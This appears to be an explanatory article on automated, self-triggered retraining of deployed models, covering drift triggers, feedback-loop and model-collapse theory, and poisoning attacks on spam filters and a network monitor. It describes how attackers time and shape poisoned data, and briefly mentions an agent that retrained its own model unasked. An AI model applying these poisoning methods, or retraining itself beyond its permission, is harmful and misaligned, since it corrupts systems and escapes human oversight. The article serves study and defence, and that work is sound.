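# Risks of self-triggered retraining in deployed AI systems

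## How a deployed model comes to be retrained without a human decision

In self-triggered retraining, a deployed machine-learning system starts an update to its own model without a human deciding on that particular update. The trigger may be a timer, an alarm from a monitoring program, a stream of user feedback or a software agent's choice. The models range from small predictors that flag fraudulent payments to language models that learn from their users' reactions. Engineers call the wider discipline of running such systems MLOps, short for machine learning operations.

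People still choose the data sources, write the tests and set the thresholds, but they do this once, for the pipeline that produces models. The pipeline then runs for months. Google Cloud's engineering guide *MLOps* explains that a team working by hand deploys a trained model, whereas an automated team deploys "a whole training pipeline, which automatically and recurrently runs".

### Weights, training and checkpoints

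A machine-learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned during training. In a neural network these are mostly weights, which set the strength of the connections between processing units. Training repeatedly gives the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two broad stages of training for large general-purpose models. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Post-training then refines the model, partly through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data.

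Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so developers can repeat it after release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "continual fine-tuning" for a sequence of such updates, each starting from the previous version. Each new version therefore begins with whatever the last one learned, good or bad. Smaller predictive models are often retrained from scratch on recent data instead.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* defines it as a snapshot of the model's state at a specific point in the tuning process. A live system runs one checkpoint at a time. Retraining produces a new checkpoint, and deployment replaces the old one with it. An engineer who compares the two files will see millions or billions of slightly different numbers but learn little about how the new model will behave, so they have to test it.

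A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. A developer may rewrite the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with the user's request. The system may store notes about a user and reuse them in later conversations, or it may retrieve documents from a database that someone has since edited. Its outputs may also shift because different people have begun using it. Only a change to the weights counts as retraining, but someone who notices odd behaviour from outside usually can't tell which of these has happened. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model and distinguishes adding context, through prompts and retrieved documents, from updating parameters through retraining. Changes to the weights are harder to inspect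 and reverse, because a person can't simply read and delete them like a prompt or a stored note, and the dependable way to undo them is to restore an earlier checkpoint.

### One update from start to finish

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers are about to cancel. The live system logs every prediction and its inputs, such as how much each subscriber has been listening.

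The pipeline needs the right answers, called labels, to learn from these logs, and they come late. A cancellation becomes certain only after a period of inactivity. Leest and colleagues note that a loan default may come to light months after the lending decision. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a label is a user's rating or correction. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, advises teams to automate the labelling of high-confidence cases where they can and to send ambiguous ones to human annotators. A person may therefore label some of the training data without deciding whether to update the model.

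The pipeline then checks the data. If the data breaks the expected format, for example with a missing column or impossible values for a feature, Google Cloud recommends stopping the pipeline so that the team can investigate. If the format is fine but the statistics have changed significantly, Google's guide treats the change as a new pattern in the world and a reason to retrain. This is a sensible default, but it sorts records by their form, so a well-formed record with false contents goes into the training set.

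Once a trigger fires, the training job produces a candidate checkpoint, which must pass a gate (a check by software or a person) before it reaches users. The gate usually compares the candidate with the current model on examples that neither has trained on. Google Cloud also advises teams to compare results across segments of the data, such as customer regions. Felipe Almeida, in an account of retraining at the digital bank Nubank, gives an example in which the retrained model was better overall but worse for one subgroup. A candidate that passes may go first to a small share of live traffic, in what is called a canary release, and then to everyone. Monitoring then resumes and can trigger the next training run.

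Some systems deploy a retrained model automatically, while others require a person to approve it first. *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025), a design for a development environment, describes a pipeline that retrains, evaluates and deploys a model without manual intervention. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product for detecting faults in industrial equipment that offers both options. Customers can let the service promote the best-performing model, or they can review its metrics and choose a version themselves. In a separate AWS tutorial on drift monitoring, a data scientist approves the model before it reaches production. Almeida also prefers human approval. He thinks automatic deployment is probably not worth it at Nubank's scale of risk, and he suggests that the pipeline end by opening a request that shows both models' scores and needs someone's approval.

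Product pages and designs show what teams can do, but they are poor evidence of how many do it. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) describes retraining as still often manual, with humans starting the process.

### What starts a run

The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule. A person picks the interval, and the system then retrains at that interval without further human decisions. *When to Retrain* (2026), an empirical comparison of retraining policies, gives the example of a budget of 20 retrainings over a stream of 10,000 steps, or one every 500 steps. The schedule is predictable and random noise can't set it off, but it uses up the budget at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

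A volume trigger starts retraining when enough new data has arrived. A person only sets the threshold, such as a thousand new labelled examples, or a rule that any new batch is enough. Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* describes a pipeline that runs on a schedule or whenever new data enters the dataset. It sends an email notification after its evaluation job, so the recipient learns of a run that has already happened. Anyone who can add records can also influence when the next run begins.

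Falling performance seems a more direct reason to retrain, but measuring it requires labels, and someone must still choose how large a fall matters. *When to Retrain* explains that a low error threshold triggers retraining in response to noise and uses up the budget early, while a high one lets errors accumulate before anything happens. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraudulent business deposits, would alert people when a 30-day average of its main performance measure falls more than 5% below baseline, and retraining would begin only after they approve. The same measurement could just as easily start retraining without their approval.

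Because labels arrive slowly, many teams monitor the inputs instead. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, P(X), such as when the streaming service gains many older subscribers. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y | X). For example, if people who rarely listen used to cancel but now tend to stay, the old model is wrong about them even though they look the same as before. Teams can compare inputs without labels, but they generally need labels to detect concept drift. The terms are used loosely, and Google Cloud uses "concept drift" for changes in the inputs. With either kind of monitor, a person chooses the statistic and the threshold, but no one has to review each alarm.

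With continuous feedback, retraining needs no separate alarm to trigger it. The system converts users' reactions into a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase, and produces new checkpoints at short intervals, roughly every five hours for the coding tool Cursor. People design the reward, but they don't decide on individual updates unless they also approve or reject each checkpoint.

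The last kind of trigger is an agent's own choice, and agents vary in how much they can choose. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a learned policy that either defers or fine-tunes at each decision point, based on current signs of drift, the model's performance and the expected overhead. The policy is a contextual bandit, which learns from the results of earlier choices which action works better in which circumstances. Humans set the two options and the objective, but nobody specifies the level of drift at which training starts. A general-purpose software agent with access to training tools can choose from many more actions, and in one 2026 experiment such an agent retrained its own model without being asked.

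### A drift trigger in numbers

The population stability index, or PSI, is a common measure of data drift, particularly in banking. The analyst divides the values of an input into bins and compares the share of records in each bin at training time, p, with the share now, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Identical distributions give a sum of zero. Every bin whose share has changed adds a positive amount, because (q − p) and ln(q / p) have the same sign.

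Suppose the streaming service sorts subscribers into two bins, light and heavy listeners, and the training data was split evenly between them. If light listeners now make up 70% of subscribers, their bin contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), about 0.07, and the heavy listeners' bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), about 0.10.

| Light / heavy listeners now | Light bin | Heavy bin | PSI | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.25 |
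|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | no run | no run |
| 73 / 27 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 | retrains | no run |
| 75 / 25 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 | retrains | retrains |

With a threshold of 0.2, a shift to 75/25 starts a training run but a shift to 70/30 does not. The middle row depends entirely on convention. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls anything over 0.2 a significant change, while Katalay and colleagues and *SmartMLOps Studio* use 0.25. There is not much justification for either number. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, note that banks apply these benchmarks without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) adds that the index becomes infinite if a category occurs in one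 population and not in the other. A single new product code could cause this unless the engineers have allowed for it.

A larger difficulty is that the index does not show why the data changed. Leest and colleagues simulated a fault in which the step that matches listening records to subscribers fails for a random half of them, so that their activity appears as zero. In the two-bin example, this fault would move half of the heavy listeners into the light bin and produce the 75/25 split in the bottom row. Nobody's habits have changed, and the right response would be to repair the matching step, but the index reads 0.27 and training begins. The new model then learns from records in which many apparently inactive subscribers renew, so it underestimates how strongly real inactivity predicts cancellation.

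Faults like this are common. *Artificial Intelligence – Application in Life Sciences and Beyond* (2021), a volume of symposium proceedings, gives the example of a software release that starts sending sums of money in cents where the model expects euros. Several of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reported missing or corrupted data that sharply degraded their models, and the interviewees were generally less worried about slow, natural drift. If their experience is typical, faults will cause a fair share of drift alarms.

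An attacker can produce the same reading on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, wrote that the drift detectors available at the time could not distinguish real drift from drift injected by an attacker, and they built a more resistant detector. Their detector does not protect a pipeline that relies on the PSI, which depends only on the proportion of data in each bin. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, conclude more generally that adapting to corrupted data is an error. They also observe that most research on drift assumes a detected change calls for an update.

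### Why teams automate

Teams accept these hazards because a model can also get worse if it is left alone. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* tested four kinds of model on 32 datasets and found that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. Drift in the data did not explain all of the decline, so a drift monitor may miss some of it. In medicine, *Validation is not enough* describes a consensus that degradation after deployment is expected, common and potentially harmful.

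Retraining by hand is slow. Someone has to assemble the data, run the training, compare the results and hand the model to another team, and an organisation with many models has to do this for each one. According to Google Cloud, teams with a fully manual process release a new version only a couple of times a year, which is not often enough for a shop whose recommendations should follow fashion.

The measured gains from automatic retraining are modest. Katalay and colleagues compared a model left alone with three automatic strategies on anomaly-detection datasets. The untouched model averaged 0.69 accuracy, while a fixed schedule and their drift-triggered pipeline both averaged 0.75. The untouched model's results varied so much, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that the difference is weak evidence that retraining improved accuracy. The saving is clearer, since the drift-triggered pipeline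 retrained 1.4 times on average, against three for the schedule, at about two thirds of the cost. Sadeghian and colleagues tested policies on 13 data streams and scored each by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. Policies that retrained frequently did best when retraining was cheap, even against a more cautious policy that the team had designed.

### What an unattended update can damage

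Four risks follow from taking the human decision out:

- In a feedback loop, a model's outputs affect the data on which it later trains, so that its mistakes can reinforce themselves.
- Through data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples or ratings in the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants.
- Behavioural drift changes what the model does from one version to the next, possibly while every monitored score stays level.
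- A pipeline that keeps poor lineage, the record linking each checkpoint to its parent, data, code, trigger, test results and approver, may leave nobody able to establish what changed or why.

All four apply to a model that predicts cancellations, but they matter more in an alignment-relevant system, where learned behaviour itself serves as a safeguard. When a chatbot refuses to help with a poisoning, or an agent honestly reports a failed task, it does so largely because of its weights. Developers produce this behaviour partly through safety fine-tuning, and any later training run can weaken it.

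The gate protects only against losses that it measures. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formally defines a specification as an evaluation dataset, a list of quality measures and a threshold for each. Under this definition, a gate accepts a system if its estimated scores satisfy every threshold, so a property with no measure on the list can't cause a rejection, however badly it deteriorates. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on the conversations that users rated highly, and its gate tests accuracy, speed and expected rating. People rarely give high ratings to refusals, so a candidate that refuses less could pass all three tests and replace a safer model within the hour.

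Alenezi's scheme can include measures such as toxicity, and a team could add tests of refusal and honesty. But the team has to think of these tests in advance, since production data will seldom show that they are needed. When a fraud model gets worse, customers eventually dispute the charges, and their disputes provide labels. A user who gets dangerous help from a chatbot, however, has no reason to complain and may well leave a good rating.

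## Theory: what happens when a model learns from the effects of its own outputs

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, the deployed model may have caused the change. A bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk makes some of them more likely to default, and its next model trains on those defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Performative Prediction*, where they call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Engineering accounts of drift, however, usually place the cause outside the system. Alenezi, for example, represents drift as a data distribution that changes with time, whichever model is running.

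The theory gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. Related work covers models that determine which data arrive, and generative models that train on the output of earlier models.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. Their distribution map D assigns to each model the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once the model is deployed. They assume this map stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

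The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁, the earth mover's distance, measures how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The model has no effect on its data when ε = 0, but a small update can change the data greatly when ε is large.

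Repeated retraining deploys a model, collects the data that result and fits the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining returns unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth and ε < γ/β. A γ-strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has one lowest point and no flat stretch around it. The gradient, or slope, of a β-smooth loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

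The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. If they start a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr. Because the loss is smooth, this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr. Because the loss is also strongly convex, this change moves the lowest point by at most βεr/γ. The two models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)r apart after one round. If ε < γ/β, then εβ/γ is below one and each round brings the models closer. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads to it.

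Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. For example, suppose an outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. No finite ε describes that jump, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

### A worked example

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Average viewing is 10 + εθ minutes, where θ is the prediction, and each retraining sets θ to the average just observed. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε < 1. The table starts from θ = 0 and shows what happens after each retraining.

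| Retraining | Prediction (ε = 0.5) | Actual mean | Error | Prediction (ε = 1.1) | Actual mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 33.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 | none | none | none |

With ε = 1.1, the prediction grows without limit. The error in minutes also grows, so a monitor that tracks it would eventually raise an alarm. But the error as a percentage of actual viewing falls from 52% to 37% to 29% and approaches about 9%, so the model would seem to improve steadily to a team that tracks percentage error.

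With ε = 0.5 the loop is harder to notice. At the stable point of 20 the model has no average error, although people now watch twice as much as they would if the service predicted zero. An accuracy monitor shows no problem, and a drift monitor raises no alert because the data have stopped changing. Someone would have to compare the current model with something fixed, such as an earlier reference model, to see the change.

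A team can also estimate the strength of the feedback from old models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that three successive models are enough in a simple case like this one. The predictions rise by 5 from 10 to 15, then by 2.5 to 17.5, and the ratio of the second step to the first is ε = 0.5. A team that keeps its checkpoints could make this estimate before the loop settles. The estimate is valid only if nothing else changes in the meantime, because outside drift also alters the steps.

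### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that result from its own use. The two coincide in the viewing example but differ in a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

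When μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is wrong on average, its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that, for a strongly convex loss whose rate of change with the data is at most L, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other. This is reassuring about accuracy, but both definitions rank models by predictive loss alone, not by whether the bank's customers are better off.

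### Strong feedback and sudden jumps

The 2020 theorem covers weak feedback, and two papers from 2026 cover stronger feedback. Hardt assumes that each outcome is the sum of a stable signal that the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video, and the model's own prediction multiplied by the feedback strength. Penalizing large predictions divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ, where δ is the strength of the penalty. The loop then converges whenever the absolute value of the feedback strength is less than 1 + δ.

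In the runaway case above, a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the prediction settle at 25 minutes. Actual viewing is then 37.5 minutes, so the model's prediction stays 12.5 minutes too low permanently. Hardt accepts this error because the ranking of items stays correct even when their absolute scores are wrong. If clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, retraining with a suitable penalty still ends up ranking items by quality.

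That result holds only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also considers uneven feedback, which can change the ranking. For example, a video with a baseline of 10 minutes and feedback of 0.5 settles at 20 minutes, while a better one with a baseline of 12 minutes and feedback of 0.2 settles at 15. Feedback on real platforms is probably uneven, since some material gains far more from promotion than other material.

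In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop all assumptions about how people respond, because decisions often involve cutoffs. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, use a predicted chance of graduation to decide which students get extra help, and actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff. With jumps like these, a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

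Farina and Perdomo propose keeping every model that retraining produces and choosing one at random for each prediction. If each model trains on all the data so far, the mixture becomes stable under fairly general conditions, meaning that no single model in its place would have done better on average over the data the mixture generated. This guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary pipeline, because it serves only its newest checkpoint.

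### Data that come only from the places a model selects

In the viewing example, the service observes every outcome, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this problem to the stable-point framework. The classic analysis, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), examines software that sends officers to areas with high predicted crime and then trains on the crimes they find there.

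They model a city with two regions and one officer as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each region. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. The mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

When both regions have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so the mix has no tendency to settle at an even split even though the regions are identical. The result is worse when the rates differ. If one region has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer ends up going to the second region all the time, with probability one. This happens because the slightly higher rate adds balls slightly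 faster, which leads to more visits and therefore more records.

Ensign and colleagues repeated this with drug-crime figures for two Oakland neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood with higher estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of the police, in proportion to that use, but the urn simulation eventually allocated it 100%. Residents' reports reduce the error because they come in regardless of where officers are sent. When reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives that neighbourhood about 60%, which is still too high, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime accurately.

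Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the officer visits. If the officer visits region A 90% of the time and region B 10%, the system drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If p is the share of visits to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, a new record from A enters the data with probability p × λ_A × (1 − p), and one from B with probability (1 − p) × λ_B × p. The visiting rates cancel, so the ratio of new records from A and B matches the ratio of their crime rates. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, this filter moved the allocations towards the correct share, though they remained noisy.

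The filter works on the inputs, so a team could add it to an existing pipeline without changing the model. However, the team must know how likely the system was to select each case, which a log of outcomes alone doesn't include. Reweighting also can't provide information about a region that nobody visits. Ensign and colleagues add that the correction may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow actual crime, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of offence.

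### Model collapse

A generative model produces data, such as text or images, that can make up its successor's entire training set. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of what happens when models are trained this way. In early model collapse, the model loses information about rare cases in the original data (the tails of the distribution). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

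They trace the process to three kinds of error that build up over generations: each model sees a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training procedure is imperfect. Finite samples alone can cause the process. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows a model declining a particular dangerous request, and each new model trains on 1,000 conversations generated by the last. The chance that a sample contains no such refusal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. A successor that exactly reproduced a sample without refusals would never refuse that request, and later samples could not restore the behaviour. Over enough generations, only one kind of output would remain.

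Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for models that fit a bell curve to their data. The variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this distance grows because the mean drifts ever further away, not because the tails vanish.

The experiment on a language model gave milder results. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned each successor on text from the one before. Performance fell when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept 10%. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) re-analysed the published curves over ten generations and found that most of the damage came within one generation, after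 which the error levelled off. In the 2023 version of the experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues put this plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's error, which makes the model clearly worse but not useless.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' theorems assume that each generation's data replace everything before them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the data accumulate instead. For linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relation to noisy data, they compared the expected test error after n generations:

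- replacing the data: c × n
- accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6

The constant c depends on the noise, the number of inputs and the amount of data per generation. After ten generations, the squared error is 10c if each new batch of data replaces the previous one, and about 1.55c if the batches accumulate. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds c/n² to the squared error, and the sum of these contributions stays bounded as the number of generations grows.

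Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose over the generations when they replaced the earlier data with model outputs, but held steady or fell when they added the outputs to it. The amount of data didn't explain the difference, because performance still declined when they enlarged a wholly synthetic dataset to the same size. With image models, error rose slowly even when they kept the earlier data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

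Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare cases. They regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat, but argue that the catastrophic forms of collapse depend on deleting old data, which the developers of large models don't do in pre-training.

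Their argument about pre-training applies poorly to automated retraining after release, because a pipeline that trains on a recent window of logs discards its old data. In the Oakland simulations, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop arises when a team repeatedly fine-tunes a pre-trained model on generated data. So whether the accumulation result protects a given system depends on how long the system keeps its data, which people often decide based on cost or privacy.

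### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work examines how much fresh data a loop needs. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) derives the exact error for a simplified language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. If a share α of every training set is fresh and the set's size stays constant, the error settles at roughly 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that of the first model. This is 1.3 times when half the data is fresh and about 5 times when a tenth is. If the training sets keep growing, the error can fall to zero, but accumulating old data without adding fresh data can't improve on the first model.

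Removing synthetic text with a detector raises the fresh share of the training data, but it also throws data away. If a training set is 10% fresh and the detector keeps 90% of the fresh text and 20% of the synthetic text, the fresh share rises to a third, but only 27% of the data remain. Under Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, the final error then rises from about 5 times the original error to almost 7 times, unless the team collects more data to make up for the loss.

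*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that mixing in even a small share of synthetic data can leave an error that no amount of extra data removes, although training in two stages avoids this. Bakshi and Chakraborty's more optimistic result assumes that the synthetic data comes from the latest model, which gets better as the loop improves, whereas the regression paper studies synthetic labels that follow a different rule from the real ones. A pipeline whose labels come from an older, flawed model is closer to the regression case.

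Accumulating old data protects a model against sampling noise but also preserves its early mistakes. Hardt analysed an idealised loop with unlimited data, in which the only error is a flaw inherited from the first model. If each round uses 10% fresh data and 90% output from the latest model, the flaw shrinks by a tenth every round and halves in about seven. If the pipeline instead keeps everything it has generated and adds batches in the same proportions, the flaw shrinks roughly as t^−0.1, where t is the number of rounds, so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold for the flaw to halve.

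Average error can hide other changes in a model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many hypothetical runs offer limited guidance, because a developer trains only one sequence of models. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered 3,000 questions, trained on its own answers and repeated the process. The model grew more confident in its answers with each round, while its knowledge changed far less. Mixing in reference data overcorrected the problem. Training on only the most confident answers made the overconfidence worse, though that result comes from a single random seed.

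Models also differ in how quickly they lose variety, so a rate measured on one model does not reliably predict the rate for another. *Break Step* (2026) ran self-training loops on eight public models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, reusing the same random seed in each generation. Variety of vocabulary fell fastest in models from the StableLM, Minitron and Granite families and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B.

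These results don't settle whether self-training can keep improving a model. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this the most contested empirical question in its field. It also describes a self-confirming loop, which arises when the same weights generate the training data and judge its quality. The judge shares the generator's mistakes, so the loop rewards the errors the model is most confident about. A gate that relies on a candidate's grading of its own answers would have the same weakness.

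### Where language models depart from the theory

The 2020 convergence theorem doesn't apply to large language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates strong convexity and smoothness of the loss as both sufficient and necessary for the theorem's guarantee, and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. The network therefore has many equally good sets of weights, and the distance between two sets is a poor measure of how differently the network behaves with each.

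The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the best possible fit. Continual fine-tuning takes a limited number of steps from the previous checkpoint, so the result depends on the model's earlier training. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for a version that takes one small step at a time, but the proof still requires a strongly convex loss and an even smaller ε.

The distribution map is also unlikely to stay fixed. People learn what a chatbot will do, share tricks and switch to competitors, so the same checkpoint released twice may meet different conversations. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far, but they prove it only for training algorithms that need a convex loss. A small sensitivity is doubtful for safeguards too, because a model either refuses a request or answers it, and a slight change in its weights can switch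 it from one to the other and change everything the user writes next.

Perdomo and colleagues study models that predict outcomes, whereas a chatbot trained on user reactions is trained to improve those reactions. Training therefore strengthens its influence on users, which may lead to reward hacking. Even simple filtering acts as optimisation. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a 2024 result that retraining on outputs selected by a reward model amounts to optimising for the preferences the reward model encodes. The collapse theorems mostly assume unselected samples, so they don't predict how such a loop will develop.

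The more hopeful results depend on fresh data that the model hasn't influenced. Hardt's analysis of language models assumes a steady source of such data and requires every relevant context to remain in the training set. Chat logs may meet neither condition. Users write their messages in reply to the model, and those who are refused may stop asking, which would make examples of refusal scarce. To get the protection these theorems describe, a team would have to set aside examples that no deployed model has shaped, including rare ones, and keep them in every later training run.

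## Experiments on poisoning the data that triggers and feeds an update

In the policing model, the feedback loop causes harm even though nobody tries to mislead the software. A pipeline that trains on whatever data arrives is also vulnerable to deliberate poisoning. Researchers were testing such attacks on regularly retrained systems by 2008.

### What repeated updates give an attacker

Automated retraining gives an attacker a new chance to get data into the training set at every run, instead of the single chance they have when a model is trained once. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warn that an attacker can make a weak attack much stronger by coordinating it over many rounds of retraining.

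The attacker may also be able to trigger a retraining run early, for instance by submitting enough records to reach a volume threshold. Once the new model is live, the attacker can query it to see whether the attack worked. That means waiting up to a week if retraining is weekly, but with a new checkpoint every five hours, an attacker could test several variations in a day.

Attackers can interfere with retraining at different points. If an email filter learns from incoming mail, anyone who sends it mail supplies whole training examples. A chatbot user can't write the model's answers but can poison the reward signal by rating them. An attack on the drift detector affects whether and when the model retrains. Most experiments concern training examples. Some recent work covers ratings, and much less covers drift detectors.

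### Spam filters that retrain on received mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. Their attacker can only send messages, which are always labelled as spam in the training data. The attacker wants to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off.

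SpamBayes gives each word a score. Before some smoothing, the score is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take a training set of 5,000 messages of each kind and a rare word found in 10 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.2. If 101 attack messages contain the word, the score jumps to 0.73. A common word found in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages also starts at 0.2 but rises only to 0.23. Huang and colleagues explain that a given rare word seldom turns up in a new message, but a new message usually contains several rare words. An attack that covers a large vocabulary therefore affects most mail.

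The experiment used a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the company Enron. When attack messages made up 1% of the set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A check on length might have caught the attack messages, which at 2% of the set contained over six times as many words as all the original mail together. Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to such checks.

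They also tested a targeted attack, in which a dishonest contractor tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. This attack is harder to notice because it doesn't have to affect other mail, and a gate that measures average accuracy would probably let the new filter through.

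### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the traffic, and it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. Every week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged as anomalous.

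The attacker first adds extra traffic along the route of the later flood, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods when trained on clean data, and 28% after one week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The attacker had to raise average traffic by roughly 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods after one week.

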